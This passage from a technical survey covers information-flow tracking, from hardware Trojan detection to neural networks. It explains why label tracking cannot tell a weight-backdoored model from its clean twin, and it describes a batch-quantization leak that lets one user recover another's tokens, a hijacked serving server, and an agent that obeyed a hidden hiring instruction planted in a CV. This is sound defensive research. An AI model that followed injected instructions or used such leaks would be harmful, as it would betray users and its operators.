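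For the last RSA Trojan in the table, Hu and colleagues wrote a rule that required a flow instead of forbidding one. They labelled individual key bits and required the ciphertext always to carry the label, because they did not know which register held the key and so could not write a rule against overwriting it. The proof failed, which meant that the circuit could encrypt without using the real key. A sound tracker is especially trustworthy for this kind of rule because a missing label shows that there was no flow, even though a label that is present may be a false alarm. The same analysis also found that the time at which the chip signalled that its result was ready depended on the key, a flaw that nobody had planted.

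The method follows only logical signals, so it misses Trojans that leak data through power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. Hu and colleagues also excluded Trojans that only stop the chip working or slow it down. Benchmark Trojans are probably easier to detect than real ones. Maragkou and Jantsch (2023) observe in *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* that known attacks in the field are much more complicated than the ones researchers build.

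Their survey describes another way to recover a trigger. Chip makers have long used software that generates test inputs for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. An analyst can run this software as if a secret bit had such a fault. If the software finds an input for which the fault changes an output, the secret bit affects that output, and the input contains the trigger. In effect, the software searches for two runs that violate noninterference.

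### Simulation and static proof

A simulation tracks labels for one test at a time. With t = 0, the AND rule correctly shows no flow from s, so even with precise rules, a tester who never sets t to 1 will miss the leak. A merging rule would flag every run, but it would also flag the clean twin. A static proof leaves t open, searches for any value at which the label reaches y, and finds the trigger, t = 1.

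One response to the weakness of simulation is to measure how much the tests covered. Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, graph all the possible flows in a design and compute the share of paths that a set of tests activates between two signals. If the share is low, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there is no leak. They applied this to the memory controller of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, with rules that key information must not reach any signal outside a stated boundary.

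Static analysis covers all inputs, but it may report paths that no run can take. Ryan, Gregoire and Sturton (2023), in *Augmented Symbolic Execution for Information Flow in Hardware Designs*, describe a small circuit in which a secret reaches a light only if a counter has the right value at two successive steps. If one number is changed, the two conditions can never hold in sequence, but the path is still in the graph. Their tool checks each path by symbolic execution, which runs the design on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions for each branch. It automatically settled 86–90% of paths by ruling them out or finding inputs that produce a real flow. They warn that the tool is less likely to find malicious flaws than honest mistakes, since an attacker will try to make the flow look harmless.

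Static analysis can be very fast if it leaves some flows untracked. The framework in *Qihe* (2026) ran 42 different analyses on a processor design of 1.8 million lines in about five minutes. Its taint analysis found 15 of 19 leaks in Trust-HUB designs. All four misses were implicit flows, which it does not track.

*Qihe* also caught a Trojan that simulation could not have triggered, because the attacker made the trigger depend on X, the value chip design languages use for "unknown". A simulator treats an `if` on X as false, but a physical chip has only 0 and 1, so the condition may be true there. *Qihe* followed the X from its origin to the `if`, much as it would follow a label. The compiler backdoors of Chen and colleagues exploit a similar difference between the model that people inspect and the one that runs.

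Language models can also do the tracing. *LLM-IFT* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 14 Trust-HUB designs that leak, along with clean versions. Given a whole design at once, GPT-4o had a success rate of 64% and a false-positive rate of 71%. When the researchers split the design into modules and passed the findings from one to the next, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both reached a 100% success rate with no false positives, while Qwen Plus and Llama 3.3 reached 81%. Newer models would presumably do better, though Trust-HUB is public and the models may have seen its Trojans in training. Because a model's verdict comes without a proof, it might be most useful for suggesting suspicious paths that a solver then checks.

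The most rigorous option is to prove noninterference directly by self-composition, which compares two copies of the design. Each copy computes real values instead of labels, so rejoining paths don't cause false alarms. The check would pass the twin and flag the backdoored network, however the circuits were laid out, but the proof is much harder. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard proof algorithm to this two-copy problem. Yang, Fan and colleagues report, however, that such tools are still limited in the size of processor and the kinds of property they can handle. Engineers can also combine the methods. Fan and colleagues use labels to find suspicious runs, then apply the two-copy check only to alarms that exact component rules do not eliminate.

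### The ciphertext exception

A correct cipher violates noninterference because its ciphertext has to depend on the key. In a good cipher, every key bit affects the whole ciphertext, so if an engineer labels the key, the label will always reach the ciphertext. The label would also reach the output if the chip printed the key, so the engineer can't tell from the label alone whether the output is ciphertext, which is safe to publish, or the key itself.

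The engineer therefore has to declassify the ciphertext, either by removing the label where it leaves the cipher or by exempting that output from the rule, as Hu and colleagues did for AES-T1700. The justification for this step has to come from cryptography rather than flow tracking. Cryptography gives reasons to believe that nobody can recover the key from the ciphertext in a feasible amount of time.

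Declassification can also hide Trojans. Two of the RSA Trojans leak the key through the ciphertext output, so a rule that exempts this output will not detect them. An additional rule, such as requiring that the message always influence the ciphertext, would catch a Trojan that outputs the bare key instead of an encrypted message, but not one that mixes a few key bits into an otherwise normal ciphertext. To catch that one, the engineer would have to check that the circuit computes the cipher correctly, which is much more work than tracking labels.

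### Three conditions for success

Gate-level tracking worked on these chips because three conditions held. First, the analysts had the complete circuit, so no flow could bypass the shadow bits. Maragkou and Jantsch point out that analysts in industry often lack the complete circuit because sellers lock their designs to prevent copying, and they conclude that the methods are not yet usable in real purchases. Second, the circuits had few legitimate flows. A key should influence the ciphertext and hardly anything else, so its arrival at a radio output was immediately suspicious. Third, someone could write a rule naming the source and the sink. The evaluation in *Qihe* excluded four Trust-HUB designs because nobody had specified their sources and sinks.

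A defender with white-box access to a neural network has the complete circuit. The rule that one user's data must not affect another user's output also meets the other two conditions. But most of the values a network computes are like the ciphertext in that they carry the label even when nothing is wrong.

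## Labels carried through a network's computation graph

Dataflow in a neural network is unusually explicit compared with ordinary software. The computation graph lists every operation and its inputs, and the network computes each number directly from earlier ones. The common explanation that labels work poorly on neural networks because the networks lack explicit dataflow is therefore wrong if taken literally.

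An engineer could turn a network into a circuit, and the gate rules for AND, OR and XOR would then apply. Quantization replaces a network's fractional numbers with small integers, often 8 bits long, and a circuit can multiply two 8-bit integers with 64 AND gates and some adders. The circuit would be enormous, though size is not the main problem. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so it would need over a billion AND gates before any simplification.

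Neural networks lack a sparse structure in which separate paths serve separate purposes. A chip designer gives the key register and the radio their own wires, so a label that travels from one to the other is informative. In a neural network, nearly every unit in a layer takes input from nearly every unit in the previous layer, and training spreads each task over many units.

### Rules for each operation

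Let L(v) be the set of labels on a value v. For weights and other constants, L(v) is empty. Simple rules can propagate labels through most of a network's operations.

| Operation | What it computes | Labels on the result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or another function of one value | f(a) | L(a) |
| Addition or multiplication | a + b, a × b | L(a) ∪ L(b) |
| Matrix multiplication by weights | yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ | the union of L(xⱼ) over all j |
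| Convolution | yᵢ from a small window around position i | the union of L(xⱼ) over the window |
| Masked attention | oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, with j ≤ i | L(qᵢ), together with L(kⱼ) and L(vⱼ) for all j ≤ i |
| Reshaping or reordering | the same values in new places | each value keeps its labels |

A convolution applies the same few weights at every position of an image, so each output value depends on a small window, commonly three pixels by three. Labels therefore spread gradually. After two such layers, a value depends on a region five pixels wide, and after three, seven pixels wide. Most image networks also shrink the picture as they go, which spreads labels faster. If every layer halves the resolution, the region is 255 pixels wide after seven layers, wider than a typical 224-pixel input. A dense layer at the end usually merges any labels that are still separate.

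In attention, qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight of token i on token j. Queries and keys contribute labels along with the values because they determine the attention weights. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so token i collects only the labels of tokens 1 to i.

A tracker gets this result only if its rules account for the mask. Software usually scores every pair of tokens and then adds a large negative constant to the forbidden scores, which makes their shares zero. The forbidden values are still in the sum, multiplied by zero, so a tracker that ignores constants when it merges labels would put every token's label on every other token. A finer rule can drop these terms, much as a 0 at an AND gate blocks the other input. But that rule can miss a flow. Zero times infinity gives an error value in computer arithmetic,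 so a later token whose value had overflowed to infinity could still affect an earlier one.

Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, use nearly the same rules to speed up the calculation of derivatives by finding out in advance which outputs depend on which inputs. In their system, an operation passes on the marks of an argument unless its derivative with respect to that argument is zero. The resulting set of marks can be too large, because the rules do not account for terms that cancel, as in a − a. Gate-level tracking makes the same error with a XOR a.

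Marks also take much less computation than the numbers. They merge by the same rule in addition and multiplication, so a tracker can merge each row of one matrix and each column of the other once, then combine the results. By Hill and Dalle's formula, this cuts the work for two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices from about two billion merges to about three million.

Their rules would need changes to be safe for security, however. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the rules treat a rounded number as independent of the original. A quantized network rounds constantly, and its labels would disappear at the first rounding. A security tracker has to keep the label, because a rounded number still reveals most of the original.

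### Dense layers and overtainting

Suppose a dense layer has three inputs, a, b and c, each with its own label, and one of its units computes 2a − b + 0.001c. The result carries all three labels, and so does the result of every other unit in the layer, as long as its weights are not exactly zero. No later operation in the table can remove a label, so every later value carries all three. If the network starts with a dense layer, its outputs therefore carry every input label.

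Language models reach this state almost as quickly. A single attention layer gives the last token the labels of the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next word from that token. Each generated word then carries every prompt label and passes them on when the software appends it to the text.

This is overtainting, but software engineers mostly use that complaint for labels on data that never depended on the source. Most of the labels here are correct, so more precise rules would remove few of them. The input c does affect the output slightly, but the label doesn't record how much.

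Labels can still spread to almost every unit after most of a network's weights are set to zero. Developers sometimes prune a network by deleting its smallest weights, and a tracker could ignore the deleted connections. Suppose pruning removes 90% of the connections at random from layers of 1,000 units, so that each unit receives input from 100 units in the previous layer. An input's label fails to reach a given unit two layers later only if none of the 100 intermediate units feeding that unit is connected to the input. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

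### The backdoored network and its twin

The small backdoored network from earlier computes y = x + ReLU(2s + 2t − 3), and its clean twin has −5 instead of −3. With separate labels on x, s and t, the rules give the following results.

| Step | Backdoored network | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | {s} | {s} |
| 2t | {t} | {t} |
| 2s + 2t plus the bias | {s, t} | {s, t} |
| ReLU | {s, t} | {s, t} |
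| y | {x, s, t} | {x, s, t} |

The same thing happens with any weight backdoor. If the rules do not use the values of the weights, the labels depend only on the computation graph and on where the analyst first placed them. A clean twin has the same graph by definition, so its labels match those of the backdoored model at every step, and no policy about where labels may go can distinguish the two.

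An analyst might get around this problem by using the values from a particular run. Hill and Dalle call this local tracking, as opposed to global tracking, which holds for all inputs. Their local rule for ReLU passes on labels only when the unit is on. With s = 1 and t = 1, the backdoored unit is on and the twin's unit is off, so the rule tells them apart, but the analyst needs the trigger for this. The local rule can also miss a real flow. With s = 0 and t = 1, the backdoored unit is off, so y doesn't get the label of s, even though changing s to 1 would change y.

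Another way to distinguish the networks is to use the weights to bound each value. If s and t lie between 0 and 1, then 2s + 2t − 5 is at most −1, so the twin's unit can never switch on. This evidence comes from the weights rather than the labels.

### Labels for users

Labels are much more useful when they stand for different users instead of different parts of one input. Somebody who alters a model's graph can make one user's request affect another's in the same batch. Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses a model's ONNX file and tries to prove that requests in a batch cannot affect each other.

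A server stacks the requests in a batch into a tensor, which is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. In the simplest case it has one row per user. A dense layer then computes

Yᵢₖ = Σⱼ XᵢⱼWⱼₖ,

where i is the user and j and k number the activations. The sum runs over j and never over i. Row 2 of the output depends on row 2 of the input and on the weights, but not on anybody else's row. So the operation that merges all the labels within a request leaves the labels of different users apart. Attention does the same in an ordinary model, since each request's tokens attend only to one another.

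For every tensor in the graph, the checker creates a shadow tensor of the same shape that holds labels instead of numbers. It first gives each user's part of the input that user's label. Weights get a neutral label because they are the same for all users and contain nothing from the current requests. (They may contain memorized training data, but the checker does not look for that kind of leak.) The checker then applies a rule for each operation in turn and compares the output's labels with the expected ones.

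A full set of labels for every number would take a lot of memory. With 64 users in a batch, each number would need 64 yes-or-no marks. Küchler and colleagues noticed that the checker does not need to know exactly which users influenced a value, only whether more than one did. It therefore keeps just the smallest and the largest user label. Two pairs combine by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

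If one value depends only on user 2 and another only on user 5, their labels are (2, 2) and (5, 5). If the model adds them, the result gets the label (2, 5). The two entries differ, which means that at least two users influenced the value, and the checker flags the model if the value reaches an output. Adding something from user 3 would leave the label at (2, 5), so the label would not record user 3's influence, but it would still show that the value combines data from more than one user.

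The neutral label is (+∞, −∞). Combining it with (2, 2) gives (2, 2), so multiplying a value by a weight, which carries the neutral label, leaves the value's label unchanged. Because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise, merging can never turn a mixed label back into a single one.

A label can be wrong even when no users' data has been mixed. If a model copied user 5's whole result into user 2's row, the label there would be (5, 5) instead of the expected (2, 2), and the checker would report the difference.

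Operations that move data need the most care. ONNX's Gather operation, for example, reads entries from given positions in a tensor. If the positions are constants, each entry can keep its label. If a user's request determines the position, the result might come from any row, and the choice of row reveals information about the request. A sound rule therefore has to merge the labels of everything the operation could select with the labels on the position. This rule covers implicit flows without running the model, and it catches a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. The checker also marks random values, because later operations must allow for any value they might take.

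Such a backdoor would be hard to find by eye. Küchler and colleagues planted two of their backdoors in Gemma-2B, a small language model with more than 4,000 operations. Together, the backdoors added 19 operations to the model and 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file.

### A survey of public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on the 519 repositories with permissive licences in the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face, leaving out the other 27. Many repositories hold the same model at several levels of precision, so the researchers kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. That left 1,680 model files, about a terabyte in total.

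| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| Leak between users through dynamic quantization | 269 | 16% |
| Undecided | 1,050 | 63% |

Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes each on a machine with 32 virtual processors and no graphics chip. A company needs to do this only once per model, so the computing time seems minor.

The undecided files are the survey's weak point, but the lack of a verdict is no reason to suspect them. The checker can reach a verdict only if the file passes ONNX's own validity test and the software can work out a fixed size for every tensor. The analyst also has to know whether the model uses batches, and which dimension of each input and output indexes the users. Finally, every operation in the model needs a propagation rule.

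Some of these obstacles come from surveying other people's models in bulk. Küchler and colleagues had to guess sizes and batch dimensions from input names and check special cases by hand, but an engineer who deploys a model should already know its sizes and batch dimensions. Software may also be able to recover this information. *Dooly* (2026), a tool for predicting the speed of language model servers, labels each dimension of every tensor by its origin, such as the number of requests or tokens. Missing propagation rules are a more lasting obstacle because developers keep inventing operations.

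Among the 630 files that did get a verdict, 43% leaked, all of them through DynamicQuantizeLinear, ONNX's operation for dynamic quantization.

### From an alarm to an attack

The leak works as follows. To round to 8 bits, the operation finds the largest and smallest values in the tensor and divides the range into 255 equal steps:

step = (max − min) / 255.

Suppose the values in a batch run from 0 to 2.55. The rounding step is 0.01, so an attacker's activation of 1.234 becomes 1.23. If another user's request in the batch contains 5.10, the step doubles to 0.02 and the attacker's 1.234 becomes 1.24. The attacker's output shifts slightly, by an amount that depends on the other user's data.

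A year later, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Quantamination*, which Küchler and colleagues had thought might be difficult. In the *Quantamination* experiments, the attacker shared a batch with one victim and saw only the probability of the top token in the attacker's own output. The attacker tried possible victim tokens on a copy of the model until one reproduced that probability. When the search finished within four hours, it recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens.

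The conditions favoured the attacker. The three models were tiny by current standards, with 1 million to 135 million parameters. The search also depended on guessing likely words first. It finished in 100 of 100 attempts when a model trained on children's stories processed more such stories, but in only 8 of 100 when the text was news. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, the probabilities varied between runs, which might obscure the signal in practice.

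Still, the setting is widespread. Foerster and colleagues found that it is the default in one mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in the dynamic quantization functions of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Choosing a separate scale for each token fixes the problem. The minimum and maximum then come from a single user's values, so the result carries only that user's label and the checker no longer flags it. Many servers already use per-token scales because they are more accurate and can be faster.

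This is a point in favour of strict labels. A tool that ignored small influences would probably have let this one through.

### What the proof assumes

The proof holds for one fixed set of input sizes. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only at another size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that a company deploys. The checker cannot handle models whose tensor shapes depend on a user's data, or models whose operations are selected while they run. A mistake in any propagation rule would undermine the result.

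The check also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. The malicious compiler described by Clifford and colleagues would defeat it by adding a trigger detector after the analyst has approved the graph. Küchler and colleagues suggest extending the method to compiled models, which seems the natural next step.

Even a non-malicious compiler sets the order of the additions in a sum, which the graph doesn't specify. In floating-point arithmetic, a different order can change the last bits of the result. *MarginGate* (2026) describes how a request processed alone and the same request in a larger batch may follow different orders. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same effect for users who send a prompt twice and get different answers.

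Strictly speaking, other people's requests can therefore affect a user's output even in a model that the checker has certified. This probably does not break the guarantee in any important way, because the order depends on the size and shape of the batch, not on what the other users wrote, and Küchler and colleagues treat sizes as public. A user might learn something about how busy the server is.

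Timing is a more serious omission. To save work, servers often store a prompt's keys and values and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. A quick reply can therefore reveal that somebody else recently sent that text. The model's graph doesn't capture this leak, so it needs a separate defence, such as *Mirage* (2026), which delays replies and shuffles the order in which it releases them. In its tests with 16 requests running at once, attackers did about as well as chance.

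### Tracking owners on a live server

The checker also relies on the server to keep each user's stored keys and values apart, but a compromised server may not. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took over a vLLM server through a known software flaw and made it use the first request's stored data for every request. When two users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model, both got a reply that greeted Alice. The model was unaltered, so checking its graph would not have detected the attack.

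The GIFT system tracks labels while the server runs. It records who owns each region of memory on the graphics chip. A kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) may process several users' requests at once. Before the kernel starts, a trusted monitor checks that all the user data feeding into each separate part of the result (such as one request's row) belongs to one person. If it does, that part gets the same owner; otherwise, the monitor blocks the kernel. Dynamic quantization across a whole batch would presumably fail this test.

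When results leave the chip, the monitor encrypts them with their owner's key, so if Bob received a copy of Alice's reply, he could not read it. Encryption declassifies the results for the same reason that a chip may publish its ciphertext.

Live tracking can be slow. An earlier tracker for graphics chips slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. Shi and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown because one user's data is usually stored together in memory, so a batch of B requests with H activations each needs only B ownership records instead of B × H. They also work out the rule for each kernel in advance and run it on the main processor while the graphics chip is busy with earlier work. GIFT reduced throughput by at most about 5%, and a version that also protects users from the company running the server reduced it by up to 10.7%.

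The rules cover 29 families of kernels. People wrote out the flows in each family by hand, then used symbolic execution to check that the code contained no others. Where a kernel's source code is unavailable, the rule has to be inferred from samples of the kernel's behaviour and may miss a flow. Like the checker, GIFT leaves out timing. The two tools are complementary because the checker proves something about a model before deployment, while GIFT monitors what a possibly compromised server does with it.

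### Separation between users and within one request

Write θ for a model's weights, X for the batch and f_θ(X)ᵢ for user i's output. The checker tries to prove that

f_θ(X)ᵢ = f_θ(X′)ᵢ whenever Xᵢ = X′ᵢ, for every choice of θ.

The last condition makes the proof possible. If no path in the graph leads from one user's row to another's, no setting of the weights can carry information between them, so the analyst doesn't have to find out what billions of weights do. The presence of a path shows only that some weights might carry information along it. The small network has a path from s to y, and information flows along it when the bias is −3 but not when it is −5.

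A check of the graph can therefore show that no weights could leak data, or that some might, but it cannot show that the weights in a particular file do. Designers can rule out leaks between users by leaving out every path between their data, because a model doesn't need to combine it. Within one request, some paths are necessary. A model that summarises a document needs a path from every word of the document to every word of the summary, and a backdoor can use the same paths.

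This limits how useful labels are even against architectural backdoors, if the backdoor affects only the request that contains the trigger. The checkerboard backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues adds a connection from the raw image to a late layer. The values in that layer would normally carry the label of every pixel already, so the new connection adds no labels. A shortcut across layers is also not suspicious in itself, since Childress and colleagues point out that many ordinary networks have them.

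Defenders can still compare the graph with a trusted one, or search it for known patterns. Childress and colleagues report that one commercial scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings of all kinds, some of them for structures that resemble architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these structures only suspicious, because nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered. They expect pattern searches to do worst when an attacker scatters the trigger logic over many layers, so that no single piece looks malicious. Label tracking avoids this weakness because it follows a flow through any number of pieces, but it needs a forbidden flow to look for.

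A backdoor in the weights does not change the computation graph. If an attacker fine-tuned a certified language model to insert security holes into code when a particular phrase appears, rerunning the Batch Isolation Checker would produce the same labels and the same proof, and the proof would still be correct.

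## Measuring how much an input influences the output

The label rules treat all three inputs of the unit 2a − b + 0.001c alike, although c has almost no effect. A measure of influence would give c a much lower value than a or b. It would also depend on the weights, which the label rules ignore, so it might distinguish a backdoored model from its clean counterpart.

People who secure AI agents want to measure an input's influence because of overtainting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that when a prompt combines several sources, a defender can currently only assume that the output carries all their labels. It suggests graded labels that reflect how much information an output carries about each input. It also suggests removing or altering an input and measuring how the agent's choice of action changes.

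### Gradients, removal, attention and mutual information

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. For the unit above, the gradients are 2 for a, −1 for b and 0.001 for c. Training uses the same kind of calculation, so standard software computes gradients for every input at once. Gradients measure local flow, because they describe small changes around one particular input.

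An analyst can measure the influence of part of a prompt by deleting or replacing it and checking how far the probability of the original output falls. This usually takes at least one extra run of the model for each part tested. Attention weights need no extra run, since the model computes them anyway, but they only show how much one token attends to another.

Mutual information measures how much an observer learns on average. If H(S) is the uncertainty about a secret S, and H(S | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output Y, then

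I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y).

If a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output leaks 1 bit of information when it always reveals the secret and 0 bits when it is independent of the secret. The amount leaked depends on how often each input occurs, so the analyst has to assume a distribution of inputs.

*Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of gradients to track taint in ordinary software. It ran a program on about 2,000 varied inputs and trained a small neural network to predict the values at the program's sinks. It then used the network's gradients to estimate which input bytes affected which sinks. This avoids some errors of rule-based tracking. If a program computes s = a + b and then t = s − b, the rules mark t as tainted by b, but the gradient of t with respect to b is zero.

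On six programs that read files, She and colleagues checked whether the bytes with the largest gradients matched the parts of each file format that steer the program. Their method averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 58% for the best conventional tracker, and was about 40 times as fast. In a separate test on four programs, it found 98.7% of the known flows, while the best conventional tool found 78%. It missed the rest because the network imitated the program imperfectly, and it missed more when the training runs left out some of the sinks. A backdoor would presumably cause the same problem, since training runs without the trigger contain no examples of what the trigger does.

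Mutual information needs care inside a network, because two values can carry information together that neither carries alone. Let M be a random bit and R another, independent one. If one connection carries R and another carries M XOR R, each looks like a coin flip, but anyone who sees both can recover M. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, therefore count a connection with value X as carrying information about M if

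I(M; X | X′) > 0

for some set X′ of other values at the same stage. The bar means that the observer already knows X′. They proved that, with this definition, information about M that reaches the output always has an unbroken path back to the input.

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) later measured such flows in trained networks. They weakened the units that carried the most information about a protected attribute, such as sex, relative to information about the correct answer. On artificial data, this reduced the bias in the output by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Results were less clear in a network with five hidden layers, where the flow on a single connection poorly predicted the effect of cutting it.

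Venkatesh and colleagues also give a counterexample that resembles the small backdoored network. A ReLU unit receives a message and a gate variable that determines whether the message passes through. The gate variable is independent of the message, so it carries no information about it, but changing the gate variable changes how the output depends on the message. In the small network, the trigger t is the gate and s is the message. An analyst who looked only for units carrying information about s would miss the trigger.

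### Geometric Information Flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents Geometric InformationFlow, a method for language models that combines gradients and mutual information. It estimates how much a span of the prompt (a group of adjacent tokens) affects one token of the output. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers work on. These numbers can change by small amounts, whereas a word can only be swapped for another.

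The calculation has four steps:

1. Add a small random change u to the embeddings of the span and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Each number in u comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ.
2. Find the effect on the model's final activations. To a first approximation this is Ju, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all the relevant gradients.
3. Multiply by the output matrix W to get WJu, the shift in the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.
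4. Weigh that shift by how much it moves the probabilities p. The Fisher information matrix, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, does this.

Putting the steps together gives

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

For a small change u, the distance between the old and new output distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about ½uᵀMu. So M translates the sensitivity of the output into sensitivity to changes in the span. The score is

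½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where the eigenvalues λᵢ measure how strongly the output responds in independent directions. This is the exact mutual information of a simpler channel, one that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise. Štorek and colleagues chose the channel so that small changes have the same effect on it as on the model.

The formula gives a lower result when the model is nearly certain of its next token, because a small change in the span then hardly changes the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the difference between their scores grows by 2 for each unit of change in a one-number span. If the model gives one token probability p, then M = 4p(1 − p). With τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.069 bits. With p = 0.999, it gives only about 0.0003 bits, although the token scores are just as sensitive to the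 span.

### The theorem and its local scope

The main theorem states that

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where U is the random change, Y is the next token, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For small enough changes, the score therefore does not underestimate the true flow except by this error. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

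The theorem assumes that the model is smooth near the prompt, meaning that for every change δ up to some size r, the true shift in the final activations differs from Jδ by at most K‖δ‖², for some constant K. Both r and K can vary between prompts. The theorem also doesn't give a numerical error for a particular τ, and replacing one word with another may be far too large a change for the approximation to hold.

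This makes the guarantee quite different from noninterference, which covers every possible value of the protected input. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned a user's private notes into a public comment. The user's home address did not appear in the comment, and the method assigned it zero flow, compared with 9% for attention in the last layer. They present this as certifying zero flow, but the theorem supports only the conclusion that very small changes to the address's embedding would not have affected the output. A different address might still have changed the output.

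Computing M exactly takes a lot of computation, so the working system estimates its trace, the sum of the λᵢ, by sending a few random vectors through the model and back. Half the trace times τ is never below the score, and it is close to the score when τ is small. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the estimate with the fewest random vectors ranked the input tokens much as the exact calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.957. Estimating the absolute amounts of influence accurately took more random vectors.

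### Tests on prompt injection and privacy

Štorek and colleagues tested the method on agents built from six open-weight models, using three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, while AgentDAM checks whether a web agent discloses private information that the task does not require.

In one example, an agent screened a job applicant whose CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend hiring the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complied. The method attributed 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

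For the main test, the researchers ranked the context tokens by their flow into each action. They measured what share of the top 50 were known to be injected or private, and checked whether this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one. The table gives the probability, averaged over the six models, that a random run with a violation had a higher share than a random run without one, where guessing would give 50%.

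| Benchmark | Violation | Geometric Information Flow | RTBAS (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 91% | 84% |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 92% | 76% |
| AgentDAM | Privacy leak | 75% | 57% |

The method also beat GPT-5.5 at identifying important tokens by 11.2% on average, at about a ninth of the cost. But the scoring in all these comparisons relied on knowing in advance which tokens were injected or private, which a real defender wouldn't know. Influence from untrusted text may also be harmless.

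A second test therefore gave the most influential spans to another language model, which judged whether to allow the action. With one to three spans, these judges performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as the same models given the whole record. On the two injection benchmarks, a judge given one span used 27–37% as many tokens as one given the whole record. The small model Qwen 3 8B, given three spans, performed as well as GPT-5.5 given the whole record and cost less than an eightieth as much.

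The flow measurements can also come from a different model. Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse runs by one with 120 billion, which changed the judges' F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) by at most 0.7 points. This helps when the large model's weights are secret. The small change suggests that both models respond to the same features of the text. They probably do for an injected command, but not for a trigger that somebody trained into only one of them.

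### How Sightline reads attention

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different use, tracking labels through programs that build prompts by filling placeholders in a template, for instance with a user's question and a retrieved document. The tracker must determine which of these values influenced the model's answer. Assuming that all of them did is safe but creates false flows, since 12–14% of the placeholders in the paper's data had no visible effect on the answer.

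Their theory begins with a single attention head. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel with their own weights.) Write αᵢⱼ for the attention weight of token i on an earlier token j. If token j's activations hⱼ change slightly, the head's output oᵢ changes at the rate

∂oᵢ/∂hⱼ = αᵢⱼ · O[V + (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ)qᵢᵀK/√d].

Here K, V and O are the weight matrices that produce the keys, values and head's output, v̄ᵢ is the attention-weighted average of the values, and d is the dimension of the query qᵢ. The term with V covers the change in what token j contributes, and the other term covers the change in how much attention it receives. Both terms are multiplied by αᵢⱼ, so a small change in a token has no effect through a head that gives that token zero attention.

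Apart from attention, every operation in a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, acts on each token separately, so Xu and colleagues could extend the result through every layer. The first-order influence of one position on a later one is at most a sum over all routes between them, with each step scaled by its attention weight and a constant that depends on the model. This resembles the label rule for attention with a number attached to each step. If there is no route, the first-order influence is zero, whatever the weights. But softmax gives every token a nonzero weight unless a mask blocks it, so the bound rules out influence completely only where the label rule would too.

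### Why a faint signal proves little

Xu and colleagues proved that a defender cannot safely drop an input's label just because the model barely uses that input. Suppose a head divides its attention between a placeholder with value u and one other position, and gives the placeholder a share of 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰ᵘ). At u = −1 the share is about two billionths, but at u = 1 it is almost 1, and the output changes. The placeholder's value still influences the output at u = −1 because it causes the head to ignore the placeholder, just as a variable can influence a program's output by causing the program to skip a branch.

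Gradients fail in a similar way. Suppose the probability of the chosen word is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰ᵘ). At u = 1 the model is almost certain of that word, so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to u is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, even though changing u to −1 would make the model choose a different word.

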